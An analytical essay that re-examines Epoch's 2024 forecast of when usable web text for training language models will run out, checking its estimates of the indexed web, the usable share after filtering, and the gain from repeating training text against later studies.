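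Other errors, however, affect every word in the same way, and the wide interval allows for them. Google reports about twice as many hits through the programming interface that Epoch used as on its ordinary results page, and the lower counts would halve the estimate. English makes up about 45% of Common Crawl, but one observatory of online languages puts its share of the web at 20%, which would make the estimated index 2.25 times as large. Villalobos and colleagues also cite an article by C. Shepard that puts the index at 400 billion documents, well within their interval.

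Van den Bosch and colleagues tracked the indexes of Google and Bing for nine years and found that their size estimates varied dramatically, so they warned against relying on one-off estimates, including earlier ones. Villalobos and colleagues point out that Google's index nevertheless showed no lasting growth, although the number of internet users kept rising. Pages may disappear about as fast as new ones appear, since studies find that 2 to 16% of links break each year. Google may also keep its index at a fixed size and drop the least valuable pages. In that case, the page count partly reflects how much Google chooses to store, and some of the quality filtering has already happened before Epoch's calculation begins.

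### The usable share

In the 2024 revision, a text's quality depends on how well a model performs after training on it, rather than on where the text came from, as in the 2022 paper. Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without significantly harming the model. They cite two studies in support but make a mistake in describing each.

The 2024 revision puts the text lost to filtering in RefinedWeb at around 30%. Penedo and colleagues' figures show a loss of about half of the English documents. Of every 100 documents in the crawl, 48 English ones reached the quality filters, 23 passed them and about 12 survived deduplication. The 30% figure may come from a loosely worded caption, which gives the share removed by the quality filters as 24% of the "remaining" documents, although it is 24% of the original crawl.

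Filtering alone kept about 50% of the English text in RefinedWeb, which is above Epoch's range, while filtering and deduplication together kept 25%, near the middle of it. It isn't clear which figure to use, because Villalobos and colleagues intend their range for deduplicated text but calculated their published total without subtracting duplicates. If Google's index contains as many near-copies as Common Crawl, the usable share has to account for both filtering and deduplication, and 25% is the better guide. If Google has already removed most of the copies, the usable share could be higher.

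The other study, *When Less is More* (Marion, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested how much text developers can discard from a dataset that has already gone through ordinary filters. The researchers took 7.6 billion tokens of such text from the May 2022 release of Common Crawl. An existing language model, the reference model, scored each stretch of 2,048 tokens by its perplexity. The researchers then trained new models from scratch on the 10, 30, 50 or 70% of the text with the lowest, middle or highest scores. They also tried scoring text by how much of it a model could recite and by how large a model's errors on it were early in training. Neither score produced a better model than training on the whole dataset.

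Selecting text by perplexity improved training when the researchers kept the middle of the range. With a reference model of 52 billion parameters, a small model trained on the middle half of the text had 0.97% lower perplexity on held-out crawl text than one trained on all of it. The middle 30% gave an improvement of 0.80%. The text that was easiest to predict made the worst training data. Each small model trained on 33 billion tokens in total, so about 15 passes through the middle 30% worked slightly better than 4.4 passes through the full dataset.

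Marion and colleagues' dataset had 7.6 billion tokens, about 20% of the full crawl release. They drew this sample at random to save compute, so the 20% doesn't measure quality. Villalobos and colleagues mistook the 20% for the share of text that had survived filtering. Keeping half of that share would leave 10% of the original text, which is the bottom of their range.

The two studies still support a similar range when combined correctly. If rule-based filters keep half of the English text, as in RefinedWeb, and developers can then discard 50 to 70% of that half, 15 to 25% of the original text is left. This is close to 20%, the middle of Epoch's range on a logarithmic scale.

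That calculation assumes the discarded text has no value, which Marion and colleagues did not establish. Their gains from discarding text were below 1% in the main experiment and 1.5% in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so a developer short of text could keep everything and lose very little. At the larger size, discarding text at random also worked well, and in some cases beat keeping all of it. These models may have been too small, or their training too short, to need the whole dataset.

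The best text to keep may also depend on the reference model. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that it helped to keep the quarter of their text with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. In Marion and colleagues' experiments, the text with the lowest perplexity was the worst choice.

### The value of repeated text

Muennighoff and colleagues began their study partly because of the 2022 forecast, which they cited as a sign that high-quality English text would run out by 2024. At the time, nobody knew how much a second or tenth pass over the same text helped a model compared with new text. The researchers trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, for up to 900 billion tokens, on subsets of the web dataset C4. In some experiments they fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and the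 number of passes, or epochs. In others they fixed the compute and replaced part of the new text with repeats. They always repeated the whole dataset, shuffled it after each epoch and measured loss on held-out text.

Training for a few epochs did almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times had only 0.5% higher loss than one that trained once on 178 billion tokens. With a smaller model, four epochs also made no significant difference to scores on 19 language tasks.

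To generalize from these runs, the researchers assumed that each further pass loses a constant fraction of its value. Adding up the passes gives a formula for effective data, meaning the amount of new text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

U is the number of distinct tokens and R is the number of repetitions, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant that determines how fast repeated text loses its value. Fitting the formula to 182 of the runs gave R* ≈ 15.4. For four epochs, R is 3, and so

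D′ = U + 15.4 × U × (1 − e^(−3/15.4)) ≈ 3.73 × U.

The second epoch has 97% of the value of new text, the third 91% and the fourth 85%, so four epochs are worth 3.73 epochs of new text.

The researchers also fitted a version in which repeated text loses value but extra parameters do not. It matched the runs somewhat less well and gave a much lower constant, 2.9. The table shows what each version implies, as a multiple of the distinct text.

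| Epochs | Effective data with R* = 15.4 | Effective data with R* = 2.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 3.9 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 3.9 |
| No limit | 16.4 | 3.9 |

Villalobos and colleagues put the possible gain from repetition at 3 to 15 times, probably based on these two constants. The constants leave out the first pass, so the actual limits are 3.9 and 16.4. The forecast caps the gain at 5.

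The cap is sensible because further gains require much more compute. With the higher constant, a fivefold gain takes between five and six epochs, while a fifteenfold gain takes about 38. By that point, another epoch uses as much compute as the first but adds only 9% as much as new text would. A developer with enough compute could still go beyond 5, so the effective stock depends partly on how much compute developers are willing to use on repeated text.

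The formula is less certain to apply at the scale of the forecast, which concerns datasets hundreds of times larger than any in these experiments and models with trillions of parameters. Penedo and colleagues cited earlier evidence that repetition harms larger models more, and that models with more than 100 billion parameters may degrade after only a few epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues noted that the earlier researchers had repeated a small part of the data many times, rather than the whole dataset. That difference may explain the conflict, but their own largest model was less than a tenth of the size needed to test it. Researchers are still studying the question, as in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026).

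### The size of the single stock

With a usable share of 20% and a gain of 4, roughly the middle of the range from 3 to 5, the effective stock is

510 trillion × 0.2 × 4 ≈ 410 trillion tokens.

The 2024 paper estimates the stock at 400 trillion tokens. In their web summary, Villalobos and colleagues give 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. The summary also says the stock is enough to train a compute-optimal model with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which the square-root rule converts to about 410 trillion tokens, close to the paper's figure. Growth in the stock may explain the difference, since 300 trillion tokens growing by 7% a year, the rate the 2022 paper used for all language data, would reach 390 trillion in four years. The difference moves the forecast exhaustion date by only about four months.

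The published interval is narrower than the inputs suggest. If each input follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and its range is a 90% interval, the product runs from about 80 to 1,900 trillion tokens. The page count contributes most of that width.

About 100 trillion of the 400 trillion tokens are distinct text, and the rest represent the benefit of training on that text again. Under the 2022 definition of dataset size, a model that trained on 100 trillion tokens four times would have counted as using 100 trillion. In the 2024 forecast, developers exhaust the stock when they have trained on all the usable text and gained the full benefit the forecast allows for repeating it.

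### The new exhaustion dates

Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. As in 2022, they combined a projection based on past dataset growth with one based on compute. They now estimated that datasets had grown 2.4-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold in the earlier paper.

The median is easy to reproduce. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, had trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 2.4-fold growth, datasets reach 400 trillion tokens after

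t = ln(400/15) / ln(2.4) ≈ 3.28/0.88 ≈ 3.7 years,

which is around the beginning of 2028. Uncertainty about the stock accounts for only about two of the six years in the published interval. Most of the rest must come from uncertainty about demand.

Developers would reach the limit sooner if they overtrained their models. To estimate how much they might overtrain, Villalobos and colleagues modeled a company that divides its compute between training and answering users. Demand for its answers rises with the quality of the model and falls with the price. Because overtrained models are cheaper to run, the most profitable amount of overtraining depends on how strongly customers respond to quality and price.

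Under one set of assumptions, the company follows the Chinchilla ratio almost exactly, while under others it overtrains by about 5 or 100 times. The researchers chose these assumptions to illustrate the possibilities and did not estimate them from sales.

Overtraining by 5 times moves the exhaustion year to 2027, and overtraining by 100 times moves it to 2025. For the same compute, five times as many tokens per parameter requires √5, or 2.2, times as much text, which is a little less than one year of growth in training data. A hundred times as many requires ten times as much text, or 2.6 years of growth. Before the 2024 paper came out, Meta had already trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 214 tokens per parameter, about 11 times the Chinchilla ratio.

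After exhausting the stock, developers could still train ever larger models on the same text, which Villalobos and colleagues call undertraining. They calculate that with the dataset fixed at 300 trillion tokens, undertraining could match the improvement that up to 100 times more compute would bring with unlimited text. Achieving this would take 100 to 1,000 times more compute, and progress would slow for three to six years before leveling off.

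### Epoch's explanation for the larger stock

The table compares the terms of the two forecasts, with the 2022 stocks converted to tokens.

| | High-quality stock, 2022 | Low-quality stock, 2022 | Single stock, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text included | Sources that had passed a filter of usefulness | All language data, public and private | Usable public web pages |
| Starting point | Counts of books, papers and code | Five models of the total | Estimated size of Google's index |
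| Standard of quality | Origin of the text | None | Performance of the trained model |
| Gain from repetition | None | None | Up to 5 times |
| Size in trillions of tokens | 11 | 930 | 300 to 400 |
| Past growth in datasets | 1.7-fold a year | 1.7-fold a year | 2.4-fold a year |
| Median exhaustion year | 2024 | 2032 or 2040 | 2028 |

In their web summary, Villalobos and colleagues round the old high-quality stock to 10 trillion tokens and attribute the increase over it to two discoveries. Carefully filtered web text can outperform curated text, which they say made the stock 5 times larger. Models can also train for several epochs without much loss in performance, which increased the stock by a further factor of 2 to 5.

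These factors are too small to produce either published total. Multiplying 10 trillion tokens by 5 and then by 2 to 5 gives only 100 to 250 trillion. The factor of 5 for web text is too low, because the 2024 calculation leaves about 100 trillion tokens of usable text before repetition, 10 times the old stock. A fivefold increase would give 50 trillion tokens, or 10% of the indexed web, the lowest share in Epoch's range. Using a factor of 10 for web text and 4 for repetition gives 400 trillion.

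If training datasets grow 2.4-fold a year, having ten times more text delays exhaustion by about 2.6 years, and a fourfold gain from repeating text delays it by another 1.6 years. If repetition did not help very large models, the median exhaustion date would move from 2028 to 2026.

### Why thirty times more text added only four years

The new stock is roughly 30 times larger than the old high-quality stock, but the median forecast for when data runs out moved only from 2024 to 2028, because datasets that grow 2.4-fold a year become 30 times larger in ln(30)/ln(2.4), or 3.9, years.

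At the growth rate from 2022, the same increase would have delayed exhaustion by six and a half years. The table shows when datasets would reach the size of each stock. It starts from the 2022 paper's largest dataset, about 2.5 trillion tokens in October 2022, and assumes that the stocks don't grow.

| Stock | Datasets grow 1.7-fold a year | Datasets grow 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 11 trillion tokens | 2025 | 2024 |
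| 400 trillion tokens | 2032 | 2028 |

If Epoch had changed only its estimate of the stock, the forecast would have moved into the 2030s. The higher estimate of demand made the forecast date about four years earlier than that.

### What happened to the low-quality stock

The single stock derives from the 2022 paper's low-quality stock. One of the five models behind that stock had estimated the text on indexed web pages at 221 trillion words, or about 280 trillion tokens. The 2024 calculation starts with a new estimate of the same text that is almost twice as large. It no longer counts books and papers, which had been the basis of the high-quality stock, separately. By the 2022 counts, books, papers and code together total about 5 trillion tokens, so adding them would increase the usable text by only 5%.

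Villalobos and colleagues moved private text to an appendix. For closed platforms such as Facebook, they estimated how much text each platform holds and divided it by the platform's share of web traffic to estimate the total for the whole web. These estimates ranged from 580 trillion tokens, based on Instagram, to 3,000 trillion, based on Facebook. Reddit, a public platform they included as a check, gave 140 trillion. The geometric mean across all the platforms was 760 trillion. They estimated more than 1,000 trillion tokens for instant messages and 625 trillion for email.

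By these figures, including private text would make the raw stock nearly six times larger. If private text were as useful as web text, including it would delay exhaustion by about two years. The estimates for messages and email are probably too low. Villalobos and colleagues convert an average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, but their own ratio of 0.8 words per token gives 7. Their email figure covers only one year of writing, but they compare it with text that accumulated over many years. Correcting the messages and counting ten years of email would add a little over a year to the delay.

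The raw count of 510 trillion tokens includes poor web pages, but the quality cut removes 60 to 90% of those tokens. The 2022 forecast put such pages in a stock with its own exhaustion date, while the 2024 forecast excludes them. The single stock therefore still depends on a division between good and bad text, now expressed as the usable share. Raising that share from 10 to 40% quadruples the stock and delays the exhaustion date by about 19 months.

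The 2024 equation also draws a sharper boundary than the evidence supports, counting each token either in full, including the gain from repetition, or not at all. The experiments by Marion and colleagues suggest a more gradual change, since including the weaker half of their text made the model only about 1% worse. A developer who had already trained on the best text five times might gain more from new but mediocre pages than from a sixth pass. The equation cannot represent that choice because it fixes the usable share before adjusting for repetition.

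## How much web text counts as usable

In their 2024 forecast, Villalobos and colleagues counted 10 to 40% of deduplicated web text as usable. Researchers have since measured how much text common filters keep and tested whether the discarded text is useful for training.

### Retention rates on raw crawl text

The most useful measurements come from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, in which Christopher Mohri, John Duchi and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford ran several filters on the same random sample of raw text. The sample's 670 million tokens came from DCLM-Pool, the 240 trillion tokens of pre-2023 Common Crawl text that the DataComp-LM project collected. The last column below multiplies each filter's retention rate by Epoch's estimate of 510 trillion tokens on the indexed web.

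| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Trillions of tokens left out of 510 |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 257 |
| Limits on repeated lines and phrases | 45.3% | 231 |
| English classifier | 28.2% | 144 |
| RefinedWeb rules, which include the three filters above | 13% | 66 |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 11 |

The English classifier removes 72% of the tokens, which is most of the loss in the RefinedWeb row. The remaining rules keep 46% of the English text (13/28.2). Penedo and colleagues found nearly the same share, about half, when they counted documents for the original RefinedWeb.

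In *FLUX*, a report from the company BluBridge, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) give a similar breakdown for crawl files from December 2025. They extracted 279.5 billion tokens of text, of which only 54.0 billion were English. Filtering by web address and language and removing duplicates left 42.4 billion tokens, and standard quality rules reduced these to 23.4 billion. About 81% of the extracted text was therefore not in English, and the quality rules removed 45% of what remained after filtering and deduplication. Token counts probably exaggerate the non-English share, because common tokenizers split many other languages into more tokens per word than English.

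Epoch's 510 trillion tokens cover all languages, and a developer of a multilingual model has no reason to discard text because of its language. If pages in other languages pass the quality rules as often as English pages do, that developer could use 46% of the raw text, or 235 trillion tokens, which is slightly above the top of Epoch's range. A developer who wanted only English could use 13%, which is near the bottom. The choice of languages alone accounts for almost all of the difference between the top and bottom of the range.

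DCLM-Baseline falls far below it. Its rate of 2.1% would leave about 11 trillion tokens, which happens to equal the high-quality stock in the 2022 forecast. This does not confirm the older estimate, which came from counts of books, papers and code, whereas DCLM-Baseline consists of English web pages. The size of DCLM-Baseline also depends on the classifier's cutoff. The classifier keeps the highest-scoring 10% of documents, and a cutoff of 20% would have left roughly twice as much text.

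Rates from a small sample also miss most duplicates, because copies of a page are scattered across the crawl and the sample rarely includes two of them. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that near-duplicates made up 33% of a version of DCLM-Baseline built from a small part of the crawl, but 83% of one built from 20 times as many files. The complete dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6% of the pool. If 83% of those are also near-duplicates, only about 0.65 trillion are distinct. Google's index probably contains fewer copies than an archive that saves many pages repeatedly, so none of these rates applies to it exactly.

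### What a quality classifier selects

Most of the drop from 13% to 2.1% comes from the classifier, so it matters what the classifier's score measures. The classifier behind DCLM-Baseline learned to distinguish examples of good text from ordinary RefinedWeb pages. The good examples were responses to instructions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Developers usually assume that such a classifier finds web pages similar to the good examples.

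Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a paper first titled *The Data-Quality Illusion*, show that this assumption is wrong. An ideal classifier gives a page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where p_good(x) is the probability of finding such a page in the reference set of good text and p_crawl(x) the probability of finding it in the crawl. The ranking depends only on the ratio of the two. Of two pages that are equally typical of the reference set, the one that is rarer in the crawl gets the higher score. The classifier therefore selects pages for being unlike the bulk of the crawl as well as for being like the reference set.

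To test the effect of filtering, the researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on web text filtered with varying strictness, using several reference sets. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on the ARC-Easy science questions. But for every reference set except ARC-Easy, loss on the reference set itself fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered text did.

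In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether more text like the reference set would improve results further. They used a classifier to select the best 20% of a very large web dataset, which gave them more good text than they could use. A model trained on this selection scored 50.1% on ARC-Easy. They then used the selection as the reference set for a second classifier, and a model trained on the top 1% by that classifier's scores got 53.8%. They conclude that filtering works mainly by removing bad text.

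The researchers also tested whether classifier scores rank text by quality in any general sense. If they did, training on high-scoring text should also help a model predict low-scoring text, because cleaner text would be easier to learn from. The researchers found roughly this pattern when they made some documents worse by scrambling the order of tokens, but not when they used classifier scores. Those scores appear to reflect style, subject and similarity to common benchmarks, so keeping only 2.1% of the crawl does not show that the other 97.9% is bad.

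Quality filtering can make models worse at some subjects, such as program code. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared text chosen by the DCLM classifier with text chosen for variety. Their method represents each page as a list of numbers that summarizes its content, and repeatedly adds the pages that differ most from those already chosen. Models with 1.1 billion parameters predicted code worse after training on the classifier's selection, because the classifier had dropped much of the crawl's code-related text. A company building a coding assistant would therefore want to keep pages that this filter rejects.

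### Why the best filter depends on compute

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* that no filter is best for every training run. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. They started with a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs and used a popular filter to keep the 10% whose captions fit the images best. When training ran for 128 million examples, models trained on the filtered data scored 7.5 points higher on average across 18 tasks than models trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million examples, the models trained on the whole pool scored higher.

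By then a model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times and each unfiltered pair only three or four times. It had learned most of what it could from the good pairs but could still learn something new from the worse ones. The same reversal occurred with another way of scoring the pairs. Keeping the top 10 to 20% worked best in the shortest runs, but in the longest runs the loosest filter, which kept 40%, did better.

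The numbers do not carry over to language models. CLIP training compares every image with many captions at once, so doubling a dataset quadruples the possible comparisons, and Goyal and colleagues expected the reversal to come later with larger pools. The underlying argument is more general, and the repetition formula from Muennighoff and colleagues gives a rough idea of what it means for text. In that formula, after R repetitions another pass is worth e^(−R/R*) times as much as new text. Suppose that a token of mediocre new text is worth a fraction v of a token of good new text. Mediocre text becomes the better choice when

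v > e^(−R/R*), or R > R* × ln(1/v).

Text that is half as valuable becomes worth adding after about 11 repetitions of the good text with their higher estimate for R*, 15.4, and after two with their lower estimate, 2.9. The calculation treats quality as a fixed discount, which is too simple, but it shows how the usable share depends on compute. More compute allows more passes through the good text, and each pass lowers the standard that new text has to meet.

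The 2024 forecast stops counting repetition at a fivefold gain. With the higher R*, another pass over the good text at that point is still worth about 74% as much as new good text. Discarded pages would be a better choice only if they were worth more than that.

### Repeating good text or adding worse text

Experiments on language models have produced conflicting results about how many times to repeat training text. Fang and colleagues trained models on the same total number of tokens from either DCLM-Baseline, which is strictly filtered, or the RefinedWeb-style dataset it comes from, which is ten times larger. For models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, ten passes through DCLM-Baseline gave better results than one pass through the larger dataset.

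This result required doubling the weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and so limits memorization of the training text. At the default setting, the largest model averaged 48.9 across 22 tasks after ten passes over the strictly filtered text, compared with 55.0 after one pass over ten times as much text filtered the same way. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 52.3. That was still almost three points below the single-pass score, but the strictly filtered text kept its lead over RefinedWeb.

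Fang and colleagues caution that the smaller dataset is not always better. They expect that if data were much scarcer than compute, a few passes through the looser dataset would beat very many through the strict one. In their experiments, models with many training tokens per parameter tolerated more repetition, and larger models trained on the same number of tokens tolerated less.

Repetition worked even better in German, where developers have far less text than in English. *Repetition over Diversity* (Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik, 2026) started with 496 million German web documents that had already gone through basic cleaning. One classifier selected for coherent writing and kept 61% of the documents. Two stricter classifiers selected for factual content and educational value. About 5% of the documents passed all three, leaving 28 billion tokens.

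A model with 350 million parameters trained for 3.6 passes over these 28 billion tokens averaged 39.2% on six benchmarks. One trained for a single pass over 100 billion tokens of randomly chosen German text averaged 34.4%. With 1 billion parameters, the lead grew slightly, from 4.9 to 5.1 points. The smaller model kept a clear lead when the researchers doubled the training length, to 7.2 passes over the strict selection and one pass over 200 billion tokens of random text.

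Repeating strictly filtered text did not always beat training on random text. Aynetdinov and colleagues also tested a German dataset of 21 billion tokens that other researchers had filtered with smaller models. After 4.8 passes over this dataset, the model averaged 33.1%, lower than the model trained on the random text.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, came to the opposite conclusion about strict filters. They studied training mixtures that combine a scarce dataset, repeated many times, with plenty of ordinary text that never repeats. In more than 2,000 training runs, the best number of passes through the scarce dataset reached 15 to 20, well above the usual limit of about four for training on a single dataset. The fresh text apparently keeps the model from memorizing the repeated text.

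One test of filtering mixed documents selected by the DCLM classifier with unfiltered documents from the same source. The top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss up to about 5 billion training tokens, after which the top 10% did better. By 30 billion tokens, loss was 2.33 with the top 10% and 2.80 with the top 1%, so including somewhat worse text worked better than repeating the best text.

| | Fang and colleagues | Aynetdinov and colleagues | Sedova and colleagues |
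|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly filtered text | Top 10% of a RefinedWeb-style dataset | 28 billion German tokens | Top 1 or 5% of documents |
| Passes through it | Up to 10 | 3.6 and 7.2 | More than 100 in the most extreme case |
| Looser alternative | The full dataset, once | 100 or 200 billion tokens, once | Top 10% of documents, repeated less |
| Largest model, in parameters | 12.6 billion | 1 billion | 805 million |
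| Measure | Accuracy on 22 tasks | Accuracy on six benchmarks | Loss on the classifier's own training text |
| Better choice | Strict filter | Strict filter | Looser filter in longer runs |

Much of the disagreement comes from how many times each experiment repeated its data. The top 1% in Sedova and colleagues' experiment contained 26 million tokens. Even if it made up a tenth of the mixture, a run of 30 billion tokens would go through it about 115 times. The German researchers stopped at 7.2 passes and saw no sign of saturation, but a limit could easily lie between 7.2 and 115 passes.

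The studies that favored strict filters also never trained models for more than one pass over the looser text. Their results show which text to use when compute is small relative to the available text. A developer with enough compute for ten passes through RefinedWeb would need a hundred passes through DCLM-Baseline to use the same amount, and neither study tested anything like that.

The measures differ too, and experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that this matters even when budgets are equal. Stricter filters raised benchmark accuracy but eventually worsened loss on the reference set. Training on educational text, which the German filters selected, helps models score well on benchmarks such as MMLU and ARC. Sedova and colleagues measured loss on the classifier's own training text, the kind of measure that worsened under strict filtering in Nait Saada and colleagues' experiments.

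Sedova and colleagues found that larger models begin to overfit after fewer passes, although they reach a lower loss before they do. In the German experiments, however, the larger model gained more than twice as much as the smaller one from doubling the number of passes. All of these models are tiny compared with the ones in Epoch's forecast, so it is unclear whether extra passes would help those models more or less than they help smaller ones.

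### Training on the raw crawl

Mohri and colleagues asked whether a developer with enough compute should filter at all. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that any model size and length of training could reach. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on the 670-million-token sample of raw crawl text and on each of its five filtered versions. Longer training runs repeated the same text many times.

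They measured loss on C4, on FineWeb-Edu and on Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a language model. All three contain much cleaner text than the raw crawl, which should, if anything, have favored the filtered datasets.

With little compute, the raw text gave the worst results. The smallest model seemed unlikely ever to do better on raw text than on any of the datasets from the four looser filters. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did better on the raw text than on all five filtered versions, and larger models reached that point earlier. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on raw text had the lowest loss overall, 3.37.

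The strictest filter, DCLM-Baseline, keeps only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens, which is very little even for a small model. To test whether this shortage explained its worse result, the researchers repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than the RefinedWeb rules had left. The raw text still gave better results.

#### Adding junk

Models can use the raw crawl only if they can tolerate a lot of junk text. Mohri and colleagues tested this by adding two kinds of junk to their sample: random strings of letters, built from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 "words", and additional web pages with their words in random order.

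Both kinds harmed the smallest model, and the harm shrank as models grew. At 330 million parameters, all but one of the mixtures with shuffled pages ended up better than the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception had eight times as much shuffled text as real text, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" and "capital" together, so a model can learn from it which words belong to the same subject. Random strings offer no such information, and at best they had almost no effect on the larger models. A 20% dose even helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorization.

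The shuffled pages did make the model worse at predicting the first word of a document, because no earlier words show whether the document is shuffled. The researchers expect more serious harm from text that looks normal but is false, such as many pages that name Copenhagen as the capital of France.

To see how common such text is, they searched the crawl for pages related to MMLU questions on four subjects and had a language model judge them. Most pages neither supported nor contradicted the correct answer, but those that supported it outnumbered those that contradicted it by more than ten to one. This is reassuring about textbook facts, but MMLU questions have settled answers, so the result is weak evidence about disputed or commercially sensitive subjects, where false pages are probably more common.

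#### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ FLOP

A sample of 670 million tokens is a tiny part of the web, so Mohri and colleagues also tested samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters, comparing raw text only with text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. The training needed before raw text overtook filtered text grew much faster than the sample. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through the smallest sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten passes through 10 billion. The largest sample was 15 times larger than the smallest but required training on about 150 times as many tokens in total. Larger models needed fewer passes, while with a model of 80 million parameters, raw text never overtook filtered text on the largest sample.

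The researchers then extended these trends to all 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool. They calculated the crossing once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes through the text, and both results were near 10³⁰ FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the compute of the largest training run they cite, and ten times the compute projected for 2030 in the forecast they cite.

The two versions describe very different models, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Under the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 42 passes through the crawl, while the second implies one with more than 170 trillion parameters. The pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments. The trends fit the measured points almost perfectly, but they could still fail when extrapolated that far.

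The curves might never cross, because loss began to rise again after very many passes, even when the researchers adjusted the weight decay, and this could happen before the raw text catches up. Small samples contain few duplicates, so these experiments could not show how the many copies in the full crawl would affect a model. The pool dates from before 2023 and contains little text written by AI. The experiments covered only one type of model and left out the later stages of training that turn a language model into a chatbot.

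Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to use up the stock with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is one twentieth of the compute at which, by extrapolation, raw text would overtake text filtered by the RefinedWeb rules. Some filtering should therefore still help at the scale of the forecast. Epoch is right to exclude part of the web, although the excluded text would become useful to a developer with much more compute.

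### Recovering text from discarded pages

A developer may also be able to increase the usable share by editing pages. Most filters accept or reject a whole page, so a good article can be rejected because of the menus and cookie notices around it. The FLUX pipeline deletes such lines and keeps the rest, unless the deleted lines made up more than 5% of the page.

Gowtham and colleagues compared this approach with ordinary page filters by training 530-million-parameter models on the text each one kept. Page filters alone left 23.4 billion tokens, and the model trained on them had an average score of 44.2. Adding line cleaning raised the score to 44.7 but reduced the text to 21.0 billion tokens, because a page could now fail either check. FLUX was looser, replacing some of the page rules with line rules. It left 27.2 billion tokens and raised the score to 45.5.

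After the final step, quality classification, FLUX had 50 billion tokens from the full December 2025 crawl, compared with 40 billion for the DCLM method. Part of this increase comes from using two classifiers and keeping a page if it passes either one, which is unrelated to how FLUX handles lines. The second classifier selects pages similar to the training questions of nine benchmarks. The researchers evaluated their models on the same nine benchmarks, so the final scores probably overstate the general quality of the text. Even if the whole 25% increase is real, it would delay exhaustion by only about three months with datasets growing 2.4-fold a year.

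A more radical approach is to have a language model rewrite poor pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 web pages from FineWeb and instructed a model to rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. Three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5 all gave the rewritten pages higher average scores than the originals. Depending on the classifier, about 5 to 7% of the pages failed the usual cutoff of 3 before rewriting but passed afterward.

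FineWeb-Edu keeps only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens, so another 6% would increase the accepted text by around two thirds. It is unclear whether the additional pages would be worth training on. The classifiers may have been rejecting useful information because it was badly presented, or they may have accepted poor information because it was well written.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz lean towards the second explanation and treat the result as a weakness that someone could exploit to get bad content into training data. They had people use the same criteria to rate 100 documents whose scores had changed most. The human ratings averaged 0.77 points lower than those of a language model similar to the one that labelled the classifier's training data. This shows that the labels are too generous, at least for such documents. The researchers did not train a model on the rewritten pages, so the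 study does not show how well one would learn from them.

Two earlier projects, by Maini and colleagues in 2024 and Su and colleagues in 2025, used Wikipedia-style rewriting to produce training data. Both reportedly rewrote only text that had already passed a filter, so we cannot learn from them how much value remains in the pages that filters throw away. Rewriting also makes it less clear what the forecast is counting, because Epoch's stock consists of text that people wrote, while a rewritten page contains a person's information in words chosen by a model.

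### What a single quality-adjusted number can mean

The usable share of web text can be defined only for a particular training run. In Epoch's forecast, the stock runs out when a model processes about 400 trillion tokens in total. If the developer used only the 11 trillion tokens left by the DCLM-Baseline rate, the model would need about 37 passes through them, far more than the ten at which Fang and colleagues still found an advantage for strict filtering. With the RefinedWeb rules, it would need six passes through English text, or fewer than two through text in all languages.

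The looser rules are therefore the more plausible choice at that scale, and their rates of 13 to 46% are close to Epoch's 10 to 40%. This agreement supports Epoch's range better than the two studies Villalobos and colleagues cited for it. For a run of 15 trillion tokens, the size of Llama 3's training data, a much stricter filter is more plausible. The run would need fewer than two passes through the best 2% of the web, so developers would have little reason to use anything else.

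In the calculation that reproduced Epoch's 2028 median, with a fourfold gain from repetition, the DCLM-Baseline rate gives an exhaustion date in mid-2025. The RefinedWeb rate for English gives mid-2027, and the unfiltered web gives the end of 2029. A 48-fold difference in usable text moves the date by less than four and a half years.

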